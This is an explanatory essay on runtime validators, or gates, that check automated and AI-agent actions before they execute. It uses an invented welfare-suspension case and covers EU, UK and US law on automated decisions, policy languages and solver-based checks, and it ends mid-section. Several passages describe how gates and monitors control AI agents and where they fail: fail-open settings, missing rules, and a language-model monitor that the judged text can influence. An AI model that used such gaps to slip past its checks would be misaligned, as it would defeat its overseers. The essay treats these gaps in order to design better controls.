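# Runtime validators as prior justification for automated decisions

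## What a runtime validator is and what it is asked to show

A runtime validator, or gate, is a program that sits between an automated system and whatever the system can change. It checks each proposed action against rules before the action executes, then allows or blocks it. Trading firms use gates to stop mistyped orders, and hospitals use them to check doctors' electronic requests. More recently, developers have used them to check the actions of AI agents, which are language models that can operate tools such as booking systems and payment services.

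Public authorities have another reason to be interested, because some laws and policies require an automated decision to be justified before it takes effect. Lawyers would call this ex-ante justification, which means showing in advance that the decision is permissible and on what grounds. A gate seems like an easy way to provide it, since every decision goes through a check and every check leaves a record.

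A passed check shows that the action satisfied the rules the gate evaluated, on the data the gate had. It shows that the action was permissible only if further conditions hold, chiefly that the rules match the law and the data match the facts. Even a carefully built gate has this limit. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language for AI agents whose checking core has machine-checked proofs. The paper states that the core cannot enforce a rule that is missing from its policy, and that a compromised address directory can return the wrong address even when the core follows its lookup rule correctly.

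### One suspended payment

In an invented example, a welfare agency runs a system that can suspend a person's payment. The law allows a suspension if the person's recorded income exceeded a limit for two months, the agency sent notice at least 14 days earlier, no appeal is pending, and the suspension causes no undue hardship. The agency must send a written decision within 14 days of the suspension.

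That law is the norm, the text that settles whether an action is permissible. In other settings the norm may be a contract or an internal policy. The gate evaluates a rule set rather than the norm itself. Programmers wrote the rule set to express the norm in a form that a machine can check. Three of the conditions are easy to translate, since the gate can compare two income figures with the limit, subtract one date from another, and look for an open entry in the appeals register. Hardship is difficult to translate because no database has a field for it. Suppose the programmers had the gate look for a substitute, an entry in which a caseworker considered the person's circumstances and found no undue hardship.

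Suppose the limit is 1,200 euros a month, and the register shows 1,350 for March and 1,410 for April. The agency sent notice on 2 May. On 20 May the system proposes a suspension in a structured message that gives the operation, the case number and the start date. The gate fetches the records. Both months are above the limit, 18 days have passed since the notice, the appeals register has no open entry, and the file contains a caseworker's finding of no hardship, dated 15 May. The gate returns "allow", the payment system stops the payment, and the gate logs what it checked. The written decision is due by 3 June.

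Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, write a gate of this type as a function:

g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

Here the tool is the suspend operation, and the arguments are the case number and the date. The function writes nothing and calls no language model, so the same inputs always give the same answer. According to *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), nobody could verify the log afterwards if identical inputs could produce different answers on different runs. The paper also notes that the gate checks an intended action, whose output does not exist yet. On 20 May, for example, no record can show whether the agency's letter will go out by 3 June.

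Without a gate, the payment system in the example would probably accept any well-formed instruction to suspend, lawful or not. Reddy and colleagues studied tools that behave this way in a simulated airline service desk, a benchmark in which a language model handles customers' requests under a written policy. In 78% of the failures they observed with a small, older model, the database ended up in a wrong state and no tool reported an error.

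*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuller version of the same approach for insurance claims, lending and benefits. In this design, the agent cannot reach the payment system by itself. A separate connector holds the credentials and, immediately before it acts, checks with the gate that the permission is still current. The log keeps the action, the case, the actor, the outcome and every input to the decision, so that someone can later reproduce the decision without running the AI model again. The replay also repeats any mistakes in the original decision, so if software misread an amount on a form, the replay will use the same wrong amount and reach the same answer.

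Bhadane and colleagues also distinguish an approval, which is a recorded decision by a person or an authorised agent, from an allowance, which is the gate's permission to proceed. In the welfare case, the caseworker's finding of 15 May is close to an approval, and the gate's output of 20 May is an allowance that relies on it. The allowance's reliability on the question of hardship therefore depends on the caseworker. The core in *Agenra* depends on a reviewer in the same way, since it checks that the reviewer's approval exists but not whether the reviewer judged correctly.

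An audit examines a decision after the fact, using records and outcomes. An auditor who opens the file in September can find out whether the letter went out on time and whether the person fell behind on rent. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, argues that organisations often confuse the goal, the mechanism that enforces part of it, and the evidence that the mechanism ran. In his example of a purchasing agent, a gate can check that a supplier is on the approved list, but the requirement that supplier rankings be fair is left to system design, periodic audit and human review.

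A rule set can depart from the norm it encodes even when the norm is simple. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model turn written policies into rules for a gate. One clause required the agent to authenticate the user before any action. The resulting rule blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could proceed. A human clerk would have allowed those lookups, but the gate applies the faulty rule exactly as written.

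### Four outcomes

Whether the gate allows a suspension and whether the norm permits it are separate facts, so there are four combinations.

| | The gate allows it | The gate blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| **The norm permits the suspension** | Rightly allowed: the suspension of 20 May, provided the records and the caseworker's finding are correct | False positive: the person withdrew an appeal last week, but the register still lists it as open |
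| **The norm forbids the suspension** | False negative: the person appealed by post, and the letter lies unopened in the mail room | Rightly blocked: the agency sent notice only nine days ago |

The gate's log shows which of the two columns each suspension belongs in. Placing it in the right row requires someone who knows, from a source other than the gate, what the norm required in that case. This is the main difficulty for ex-ante justification, because the log entry for the person with the unopened appeal shows the same four passed tests as the entry for the lawful suspension. False negatives also include suspensions that never reached the gate and so left no log entry, for instance because an employee stopped the payment directly in the database.

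Reddy and colleagues checked the calls that their gates rejected against an independent source, the correct course of action that the airline benchmark provides for each task. The gate that checks whether a booking is eligible for cancellation rejected 161 calls, none of which were in the correct course. The gate for baggage allowances rejected 42 calls, 40 of which were in the correct course. Both gates were deterministic and ran as programmed, so a gate's consistency does not show that it is right. These counts leave out any forbidden calls that the gates let through.

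### Overriding a block, and gates that break down

Some blocks are final and others are closer to warnings. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), in which the British bank supervisor fined a Citigroup trading firm for weak controls, defines the two kinds. Both appear when a trade hits a limit. A hard block stops the trade and the individual trader cannot override it, but the trader can dismiss a soft block and carry on. At the Citigroup firm, one pop-up window listed both kinds, and traders could dismiss the soft blocks without reading them all. Hospitals make the same distinction between a "hard stop" and a "soft stop" when a doctor orders a laboratory test. Some soft stops require the doctor to enter a reason, according to the review *Interventions to improve appropriateness of laboratory testing in the intensive care unit*.

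Suppose the welfare gate responds to the nine-day-old notice with a soft block, and a busy caseworker dismisses it. The check has worked, but the unlawful suspension still takes effect. A record that the case "went through the gate" is of little use here unless it also shows the warning and who dismissed it.

A hard block is limited too, because it stops only the one proposed action. In the airline study, the agent receives a reason with each rejection and can try something else, but in one task the same gate kept blocking it and it failed all five attempts. The welfare system might likewise propose the same premature suspension every morning until the fourteenth day, which would be untidy but harmless.

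Gates also crash, or lose contact with the data they need. When that happens, a fail-open gate lets actions proceed and a fail-closed gate stops them. Reddy and colleagues chose fail-open so that bugs in the gates would not create new false positives, and their software recorded each error. Gatekeeper, a widely used gate for changes to clusters of servers, also fails open by default. Open Policy Agent's *Failing Closed*, a page of the software's documentation, explains that the rules go unenforced while the gate is unreachable, and that audit is expected to catch what got through. The page also warns that if an operator deletes every machine in a cluster with a fail-closed gate, the gate is deleted too. New machines cannot be added without the gate's approval, so the cluster cannot recover until somebody removes the gate's configuration by hand.

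Which setting is better depends on what the gate guards. For suspensions, failing closed seems safer, because people keep receiving money while engineers repair the fault. The same setting on a gate in front of outgoing payments would leave everyone unpaid. A fail-open gate creates another problem if the agency wants to use its log as a justification. Some suspensions will have taken effect unchecked, and the agency cannot tell from the absence of a block whether a suspension passed the check or never received one.

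### The reference monitor

Computer security has called this arrangement a reference monitor since 1972, when James Anderson described one in work for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Some of them would write their own programs, and one of them might be malicious. The monitor checks every attempt by a program to use data or a device against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson required the mechanism that does this to run on every attempt, to be tamper-proof, and to be small enough for people to analyse and test it to establish that it is correct.

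*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) applies these requirements to AI agents and concludes that only a mechanism outside the model can meet the first two. An instruction in the welfare system's prompt to respect the 14-day notice period would not meet them, because it works only if the model complies. Using a second language model as the monitor solves part of the problem, since that model is outside the agent, but it has to read the text of the action it is judging, and that text can influence it.

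The paper also stresses that Anderson's requirements test a mechanism and not a whole system. A welfare gate could satisfy all of them and still let through the suspension of the person whose appeal is in the mail room, because it takes its rule set and the agency's registers as given, just as Anderson's monitor took the list of authorisations as given. The requirements do support the claim that the check took place and ran as written, which is necessary for the log to justify anything.

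### Approving the system and checking the decision

"Approval" can also mean permission to put a system into service, rather than permission for a single decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as of April 2024, contains duties of both kinds. Before a federal department puts an automated decision system into production, it must complete and publish an impact assessment, which assigns the system one of four levels according to its likely effect on people. Systems at the two lower levels need no special approval to operate. The deputy head of the department must approve systems at the third level, and the Treasury Board must approve those at the fourth. The department must also prepare tests of the data and the model for unintended bias before launch.

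The directive has other requirements for individual decisions. The department must document each decision, give the people affected a meaningful explanation afterward of how and why it decided, and tell them how they can challenge the result. A gate would operate after the official has approved the system and before the person receives an explanation.

Neither kind of approval can replace the other. An official who approves the welfare system may have studied its design, its test results and even the gate's rule set, but cannot have considered an appeal that somebody posts a year later. The gate evaluates one suspension at a time. If the system proposed suspensions far more often for one group of claimants than for others in the same position, each of those suspensions could still pass all four of the gate's tests.

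## What the law requires before an automated decision

Justifying an automated decision can mean four things in law. The authority may need permission to leave the decision to a machine. It must get the facts and the legal criteria right in the individual case. It must give the person reasons they can understand and contest. Somebody may also have to assess the whole system before the authority starts using it. A gate's record helps with each to a different degree, and most with the facts and criteria.

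### Permission to decide by machine

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Suspending a welfare payment has legal effects. The article allows such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. A welfare agency has no contract with its claimants, and someone who depends on the payment can hardly consent freely, so the agency in the example needs a law that authorises automated suspensions.

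Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, although it is worded as a right, so an organisation can breach it without anybody having complained. The Court of Justice of the EU held this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21, usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that its customers made the decisions. The Court held that the score is itself a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was poor. The Court also saw a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, because the lender would then have to explain the score to the applicant and would be unable to.

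An agency therefore cannot be sure of avoiding Article 22 by having a caseworker make the final decision. If the welfare system only recommended suspensions and caseworkers accepted nearly all of them, a court might treat the recommendation as the decision. The comparison with the SCHUFA case is inexact, because SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations and the Court's concern came partly from that separation.

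The caseworker's hardship finding of 15 May probably does not take the suspension outside Article 22 either. The caseworker answered one question, and the system then decided to stop the payment. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a human reviewer should consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. A gate's block can itself be an Article 22 decision. If the gate checked outgoing payments, for example, a hard block on someone's first payment would amount to a refusal that no person had made.

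A gate can log the legal provision that the agency relies on for permission, and it can block any type of decision for which the agency has entered no provision. It cannot establish that the provision is valid. The German statute in the SCHUFA case, for example, lists the conditions under which a credit agency may count an unpaid debt in a score. One set of conditions is that the debtor received two written notices, the first at least four weeks earlier, knew the claim might reach a credit agency, and has not contested it. A programmer could quickly turn most of this into rules. But the referring court had serious doubts that the statute was compatible with Article 22, because it regulated the use of scores and not their creation. If those doubts were right, a gate could have checked every condition correctly and logged passes for scores that no valid law authorised.

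### Why a rule check cannot replace a person

When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, Article 22 requires it to offer at least human intervention, a chance for the person to express a point of view, and a way to contest the decision. For decisions authorised by law, the article requires only "suitable measures". The Court of Justice of the EU held in SCHUFA that these measures must include the same three rights, as well as technical and organisational steps to minimise errors, correct inaccurate data and prevent discrimination.

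A gate could count among the steps against errors, but not as the human intervention. It is not human, and the right exists so that the person can bring up something the process did not take into account. Suppose the claimant's landlord gave notice of eviction on 17 May, two days after the caseworker found no hardship. The gate reads the finding of 15 May and allows the suspension. Rerunning the check would give the same result, because the eviction is in no register that the gate consults. A person who heard about it could reopen the question of hardship, ask for the landlord's letter and restore the payment. For the same reason, a reviewer who opens the log, sees four passed tests and confirms the suspension adds nothing to the check.

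The gate can still enforce the procedure for the review. It can block a suspension while a request for review is open and require a reviewer other than the caseworker who made the original finding.

Article 22 does not specify when the human must step in, so an agency might stop the payment first and hear the claimant later. American constitutional law is stricter for some payments. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it ends their benefits, since a person with no other income may have nothing to live on while waiting for a decision. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) it declined to extend this requirement to disability benefits. The test it used weighs the person's interest, the government's interest, the risk of a wrong decision and the value of further safeguards. A government could argue under that test that a reliable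 gate lowers the risk of error and so weakens the case for a prior hearing. It would need evidence of the gate's error rate, which the log does not contain.

### Proposed changes to Article 22, and the UK's new rules

The EU is amending the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would have rewritten Article 22 to permit organisations to take such decisions by machine, but only in the three excepted cases. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, criticised this as a move away from the general ban. The criticism has some force about emphasis, but the Commission's text kept the same three exceptions, and the SCHUFA judgment had already made clear that such decisions are unlawful outside them.

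A smaller change in the same proposal may matter more in practice. A rejected loan applicant can currently argue that an automated refusal was not "necessary" for the contract, because an employee could have assessed the application. The Commission wanted to rule out that argument.

The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, were more cautious. In March 2026, *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomed a Council draft that appeared to drop the restructuring of Article 22. The Council's explanatory note from April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), described the aim as keeping a prohibition with limited exemptions. Its draft of 22 June, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), restored the wording about a right not to be subject to automated decisions. But the draft accepted the Commission's point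 about contracts. Recital 38 explains that an organisation may automate a decision even if a human could have made it.

The Council agreed its final mandate on 21 October 2026, four months after that draft. Parliament had not adopted a position by then. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reported more than 1,000 amendments in Parliament and no date for a vote, and Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reported that Parliament was expected to settle its position in February. Negotiations can start only after that, and Article 22 applies in its original form until they produce a law. The outcome may make little difference to the welfare agency, because the disputed clarification concerns contracts, and under the June wording the agency would still need a law authorising automated suspensions.

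The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the British version of Article 22 with four new articles. These let an organisation automate significant decisions in most cases without relying on one of the three exceptions. The organisation still needs an ordinary lawful basis for using the data, and it must tell people about the decisions, let them make representations, give them access to human intervention and let them contest the result. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved.

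The UK retains the stricter approach for sensitive data, such as health information. A suspension based on two income figures would fall under the looser rules. If the system also relied on a caseworker's hardship finding that discussed the claimant's illness, the agency would need either explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with legal authority or a contract. A single input field can therefore change which rules apply, so a gate could usefully check for sensitive data. Human intervention is compulsory under both sets of rules.

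### Facts and criteria in the individual case

Even when the law permits an automated decision, the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and the organisation must be able to demonstrate that it complies. A gate's record is most useful for this second duty. For the suspension of 20 May, the log can hold the two income figures, the limit, the date of the notice, the time the gate queried the appeals register and the version of the rule set. If the claimant later shows that the April income was 1,140 euros, not 1,410, the agency can trace the wrong figure to the register it came from and check other people's records for the same fault.

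The log would not have revealed the error on 20 May, since the gate accepts the register's figure without checking it. A gate that blocks a suspension when the tax office and the employer report different incomes would catch some errors of this kind, but would also delay some lawful suspensions.

Correct data does not ensure correct criteria, because a rule set can misstate the law and apply the error to everyone, as happened in Australia's Robodebt scheme for recovering welfare payments. The law also does not allow some criteria to be settled in advance. Private firms often process data on the basis of their "legitimate interests", which they must balance against the interests of the person concerned. In SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the EU held that national law may not definitively prescribe the result of that balancing. If a parliament may not fix the result by statute, a programmer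 can hardly fix it in a rule set. This legal obstacle would remain even if engineers could encode vague standards.

### Reasons the person can contest

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. SCHUFA told the applicant her score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose the individual factors and their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets.

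The Court of Justice considered this kind of refusal in 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither the algorithm itself nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation would suffice. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. A company that invokes trade secrets must submit the disputed information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

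Simple rules are easy to explain this way. The agency could use the log of 20 May to give the claimant both income figures and the limit, and to explain that the gate would have blocked the suspension if either month's income had been at or below the limit. The claimant could then check the figures against payslips and object. A raw log full of field names and rule identifiers would fail the Court's standard much as an algorithm would, so somebody has to rewrite it as a letter.

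The explanation becomes less adequate if something other than the four rules selected the claimant. Suppose a statistical model ranks all recipients by their likelihood of fraud, and the system proposes suspensions only for those near the top. The log records why the gate allowed this suspension, but not why the model ranked this person above a neighbour with the same income. Different data might have changed the ranking without changing any of the gate's results. The "procedure and principles actually applied" would include the ranking, so the agency would have to get that part of the explanation from the model.

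### Grounds given at the time of the decision

In American administrative law, a court can uphold an agency's decision only on grounds the agency relied on when it made the decision. The rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company had bought its preferred shares while the company was reorganising, and the Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let those shares take part on the same terms as other people's. The Commission relied on earlier court decisions about the duties of managers, but the Supreme Court found that those decisions did not support the refusal. In court the Commission also defended the refusal by citing its own experience with reorganisations. The justices would not uphold it on that ground because the Commission had not relied on that experience when it decided.

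A court judges an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave when it decided. If those grounds fail, the court normally sends the matter back, even if the agency's lawyers have since thought of better ones. The agency can still win after that. In the Chenery litigation, the Securities and Exchange Commission reconsidered, reached the same result on the basis of its experience, and won before the Supreme Court in 1947.

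A gate seems well suited to this rule because it writes its record before the action takes effect and, if the log is secure against changes, nobody can add a reason later without leaving a trace. A record from the time of the decision also gives later reviewers some protection against hindsight bias. Whether the record contains grounds depends on what the developers chose to log. The entry "policy check: pass" is only a test result, while an entry with the two incomes, the limit and the statutory provision is much closer to a reason. In *Bowman Transportation v. Arkansas-Best Freight* (1974), the US Supreme Court said it would uphold a decision of less than ideal clarity if it could reasonably discern the agency's path. A judge could probably follow the agency's reasoning on income, notice and appeals from a good log. For hardship, the log only points to the caseworker's finding, so there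 are grounds only if the caseworker wrote some down.

A further gap arises when the agency has a choice, as in the example, where the law allows a suspension under certain conditions but does not require one. The four tests show that the agency was allowed to suspend the payment, but not why it did so instead of sending a reminder or reducing the payment. If the agency's letter of 3 June included a reason that was not in the records of 20 May, such as a suspicion of undeclared savings, a court applying *Chenery* would have to ask whether the reason was an afterthought. The court might treat the letter as the decision, but by the time it was sent the claimant would have gone two weeks without money on grounds that nobody had stated.

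The agency could require the system to attach a reason to each proposal and have the gate block proposals without one. This would put a reason on record before the decision. But the gate could check only that some text was present, or that the text cited an existing provision. It could not verify that the stated reason had produced the proposal, which is a concern if a language model writes the text.

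### Assessing the system before use

The GDPR, like the Canadian directive, requires an assessment in advance. An organisation must assess the impact of any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights. Each national authority publishes a list of the processing that needs an assessment, and the June draft from the Council of the EU would replace those lists with a single European one.

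The EU's AI Act adds heavier duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, including those used to decide on public benefits. The provider must manage risks, control data quality, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging and human oversight, and meet standards of accuracy and cybersecurity. A public body must also assess such a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them, and they now apply to stand-alone systems such as the welfare agency's from 2 December 2027. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* attributes the postponement to delays in standards, guidance and the appointment of national authorities.

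The Act covers AI systems but generally not software that only executes rules written by people. It therefore probably does not cover the gate, or the welfare system if that system only compares incomes with a limit. If the welfare system ranks people with a statistical model, it is likely to be covered, and the gate's log could provide part of the automatic record the Act requires.

The prior assessment comes before there are any live decisions to log, so the log cannot supply it. The agency could run the gate on old cases and include the results in the assessment. This would show how often each rule blocks a suspension, and it might expose a rule that blocks everything. It would not reveal a bias in the model's choice of claimants, because the people the model passes over never reach the gate.

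### A licence before deployment

Malgieri and Pasquale (2023) think these prior duties do not go far enough. In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, they propose that a high-risk AI system be unlawful until its developer has shown otherwise. The developer would submit a justification statement to a public authority and prove that the system is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate for its purpose and correctable. The authority would publish the statement or a summary, and could review the statement later as the risks changed. They point out that the GDPR does not require an authority to authorise high-risk processing in advance. The AI Act requires an assessment before a product reaches the market, but the providers of most stand-alone systems carry it out themselves.

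Malgieri and Pasquale base their argument partly on the harm done when regulators act late. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked Replika, an AI companion app, and later ChatGPT. They think the authority was right to act, but many users had come to depend on the services and suffered distress when they lost them. By then, both banning the systems and leaving them in use did harm. A requirement to justify the systems beforehand would have avoided that choice. They also argue that companies treat small fines as a cost of doing business, and that regulators have far fewer resources than the firms they supervise.

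The main objection is that such a scheme would be too expensive and difficult to administer, because so many companies of all sizes now use AI. Malgieri and Pasquale accept that it may not look workable at present. They would start with the most troubling practices of the largest companies, for example by first demanding proof for systems that affect more than a million people, and then extend the scheme gradually. Licence fees would help pay for the regulators.

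The threshold is a reasonable way to limit the regulator's workload. It does less to address the cost to applicants, which would weigh most on small firms once the scheme reached them. It also fits poorly with the proposal's purpose, because a developer would not have to prove its case until its system already affected a million people, and the regulator may again face users who depend on it. Basing the threshold on the expected number of users would avoid this, but it would give developers a reason to forecast low.

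A developer could offer a gate as evidence in such an application, mainly about accuracy and how easily mistakes can be corrected. A demonstration that the gate blocks every suspension with fewer than 14 days' notice would be relevant and easy to repeat. The authority would still have to decide whether it is appropriate to suspend people's income by machine at all, because passed checks cannot settle that question.

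## How a gate decides, and what its approval proves

The welfare gate's rule for suspensions, written as a function of the tool, its arguments and the state of the records, could look like this in pseudocode:

```
check(tool, args, state):
    allow if  tool = "suspend"
         and  income last month > 1200
         and  income the month before > 1200
         and  args.start_date - notice_sent >= 14 days
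         and  open_appeals = 0
         and  hardship_finding = "no undue hardship"
    otherwise reject, naming the first condition that failed
```

On 20 May every condition holds, so the gate returns "allow". If the system had proposed the same suspension on 11 May, the notice would have been nine days old and the gate would have returned "reject: notice". The hardship condition would also have failed, because the caseworker recorded no finding until 15 May, but the gate stops at the first failure, so the second would not appear in the log. An agency that wants to learn from its log should evaluate all the conditions every time, which takes a few extra lookups.

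### Prohibitions and sufficient conditions

This rule lists conditions that together suffice for a suspension, and the gate rejects everything else. Programmers can also list what is forbidden and let the gate allow the rest:

```
reject if  args.start_date - notice_sent < 14 days
reject if  open_appeals > 0
(and so on for income and hardship)
otherwise allow
```

The two versions give the same answers on complete records but can differ when data is missing. If nobody sent a notice, the date field is empty, and in a typical database query a comparison with an empty field is never true. The second version, which lists prohibitions, therefore finds no match and allows the suspension, while the first, which lists sufficient conditions, blocks it. Approval based on a list of prohibitions shows only that none of them matched, whereas approval based on a list of sufficient conditions shows that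 the action is permitted, provided those conditions are in fact sufficient.

Logicians who study norms make a related distinction between weak permission, where nothing forbids an act, and strong permission, where some norm expressly allows it. Weak permission is usually enough for a private person. In the 1995 *Fewings* case, the English judge Mr Justice Laws held that it is not enough for public bodies, whose every action "must be justified by positive law". Public Law for Everyone's *Muddled thinking in the Supreme Court on the “third source”* (2013) notes that the legal scholar Bruce Harris disputes this, arguing that government has a source of authority besides statute and the royal prerogative. The dispute hardly affects the welfare agency, since a statute sets out when it may suspend a payment. Its gate should therefore check that the statute's conditions are met, as well as checking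 for known mistakes.

Many gates for AI agents work by prohibition. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a rule language in which each rule names a triggering event, some conditions and a response. One rule requires the agent to ask the user for confirmation before transferring money to anyone who is not a verified family member. If no rule's conditions are all met, the action goes ahead. With hand-written rules, a household robot agent carried out none of the hazardous tasks in a safety benchmark, and its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.62% to 54.26%. However, the researchers had written those rules from descriptions of the same risks. Rules written by a language model caught 70.96% of the hazardous cases, and under this design the remaining 29% proceed.

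Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon's cloud division AWS, has the opposite default. A Cedar gate allows a request only if at least one "permit" rule matches and no "forbid" rule does (*How We Built Cedar*, 2024). AWS also sells a gateway for AI agents that blocks every tool call unless a Cedar policy allows it. One sample rule in AWS documentation lets a refund agent issue refunds of less than $500. Such a gate blocks actions that the rule's writers didn't anticipate, like a refund agent trying to delete an account, but it doesn't enforce conditions they forgot to include. If the shop also requires the customer to return the goods, the sample rule still allows a $400 refund for goods that haven't been returned.

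Cedar ignores a rule that produces an error during evaluation, so where programmers put a condition can change the decision. Suppose they write the appeals condition as a "forbid" rule and the appeals field is missing for one claimant. If the missing field causes an error, Cedar ignores the "forbid" rule, and a "permit" rule can still let the suspension through. If they put the condition inside the "permit" rule instead, the same error makes Cedar ignore that rule, and the gate blocks the suspension.

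A gate built on formal logic can still work as a list of prohibitions, allowing any call that its constraints don't rule out. *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) translates an airline's policy into logical constraints and uses a solver, a program that determines whether any assignment of values satisfies a set of constraints. The gate adds the facts of the case and the statement "this call is permitted", and allows the call if the solver finds no contradiction. One machine-generated version of the constraints allowed customers to cancel bookings made within the last 24 hours but did not forbid other cancellations. The gate therefore allowed the cancellation of a three-day-old booking, because the statement that it was permitted contradicted nothing.

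A stricter test would have caught this. The gate allowed the call when Γ ∧ s ∧ p was satisfiable, where Γ is the encoded policy, s is the facts and p is "this call is permitted". This means that permission was consistent with the policy. To show that permission follows from the policy, the solver must find that Γ ∧ s ∧ ¬p is unsatisfiable. For the three-day-old booking, "not permitted" is just as consistent as "permitted", so the stricter gate would block the cancellation. The stricter gate also needs to check that Γ and s do not contradict each other, because anything follows from a contradiction. It would block every action that the encoding leaves undecided, including lawful ones.

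### Why a risk score shows neither

Many automated systems add up weighted signals and act when the total passes a threshold. Lavi (2026), in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, argues that such a score cannot replace a set of required conditions, because strength in one respect can make up for failure in another. The paper proposes a "Right-to-Act" rule, which allows a decision only if every required condition C₁, …, Cₙ holds. A scoring system allows it if

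w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ ≥ θ

where the x's are signals between 0 and 1, the w's are their weights and θ is the threshold. The proof takes a decision that fails one required condition and sets the other signals high enough to reach θ without it. The score allows that decision and the Right-to-Act rule does not, so the two are not equivalent.

Suppose the welfare agency gives income a weight of 0.4 and notice, appeals and hardship 0.2 each, with a threshold of 0.75. A claimant with an open appeal who meets the other three conditions scores 0.8 and loses the payment, even though the open appeal prohibits this. Passing the threshold therefore doesn't show that the sufficient conditions hold.

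The proof assumes that the other signals can reach the threshold alone, and an agency could prevent that. With a threshold of 0.85 and signals that are always 0 or 1, missing any single condition would keep the total too low. Lavi accepts this exception but regards the result as a set of hard conditions rather than a score, which seems right. This arrangement also breaks easily. If a programmer later gives partial credit, so that 13 days' notice counts as 13/14 of the requirement, a premature suspension scores about 0.99 and passes.

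Lavi gives the example of a platform that wants to disable an account after repeated automated flags. The score is high, but the platform lacks "sufficient contextual verification", so the Right-to-Act rule refers the case to someone or requests more information. An outcome other than plain rejection is useful here. Lavi does not explain the hardest part, which is how a program would determine that verification was sufficient, and states that choosing and calibrating the conditions is outside the paper's scope. A score may still be a sensible way to choose which cases to examine, as long as a separate check decides what happens to them.

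### Five conditions for a valid approval

For "the gate allowed it" to imply "the norm permitted it", five things must be true:

1. The action that took effect passed through the gate.
2. The data that the gate read were true when the action took effect.
3. Those data are enough to decide what the norm says about the action.
4. Whenever the rule set allows an action on true data, the norm permits that action.
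5. The gate evaluated the rule set correctly.

In this deduction, *a* is the action and *d* is the data. By condition 1, the gate's "allow" applied to *a* and not to some other action. By condition 5, the rule set does allow *a* on *d*. By condition 2, *d* was true when *a* took effect, so condition 4 applies and the norm permits *a* given *d*. By condition 3, no fact outside *d* could change that answer, so *a* was permitted.

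The argument fails if any one of the conditions is missing, as variations on the welfare example show. Suppose the gate allows the suspension of one person's payment, and a later script extends it to the whole household. The gate never checked the partner's suspension, so the log entry proves nothing about it. Or suppose the gate checks the appeals register at noon, the claimant appeals at three, and the payment system stops the payment at midnight. By then, the data the gate relied on are no longer true.

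Condition 3 fails for hardship if the gate has only ordinary records. Two claimants can have identical incomes, dates and register entries while one of them is about to be evicted. The law requires different decisions for the two, but any rule set that uses only these records must treat them the same, so it will be wrong about at least one. The agency therefore added the caseworker's finding to the records. This restores condition 3 but makes the gate depend more on condition 2, because the finding is now part of the data and has to be true.

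A rule set can also fail to match the norm when the data are perfect. For instance, the programmers may count the 14 days from the date on the draft letter, even though the agency posts it three days later. The gate can also evaluate a correct rule wrongly. If the software stores incomes as text, it may compare them character by character and rank "900" above a limit of "1200" because 9 comes after 1. The gate would then wrongly confirm that a claimant with 900 euros a month has too much income.

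Condition 4 requires that the law permit whatever the rules allow, but the rules can be stricter than the law. A rule set that requires 21 days' notice blocks some lawful suspensions, but any notice period it accepts is still lawful. A gate that blocked everything would also satisfy the condition, so meeting it doesn't show that a gate is useful.

An action can be lawful even when a condition fails. If the true April income was 1,380 euros and not 1,410, the gate used a false figure, but the suspension was still lawful. The agency would have to justify it some other way, because the gate's approval no longer proves it lawful. If the agency could show that each of the five conditions fails in at most 1% of allowed suspensions, at least 95% of those suspensions would be lawful, because the failures would affect at most 5% even if they never overlapped. A gate's log can help with conditions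 1 and 5, but it cannot supply all those percentages because the other three conditions concern the world outside the gate.

### Code, solvers and language models

Developers can write the check as ordinary code, express it in a policy language, pass it to a solver, or give the policy to a language model and ask for a verdict. The choice mainly affects condition 5 and the work needed to satisfy condition 4.

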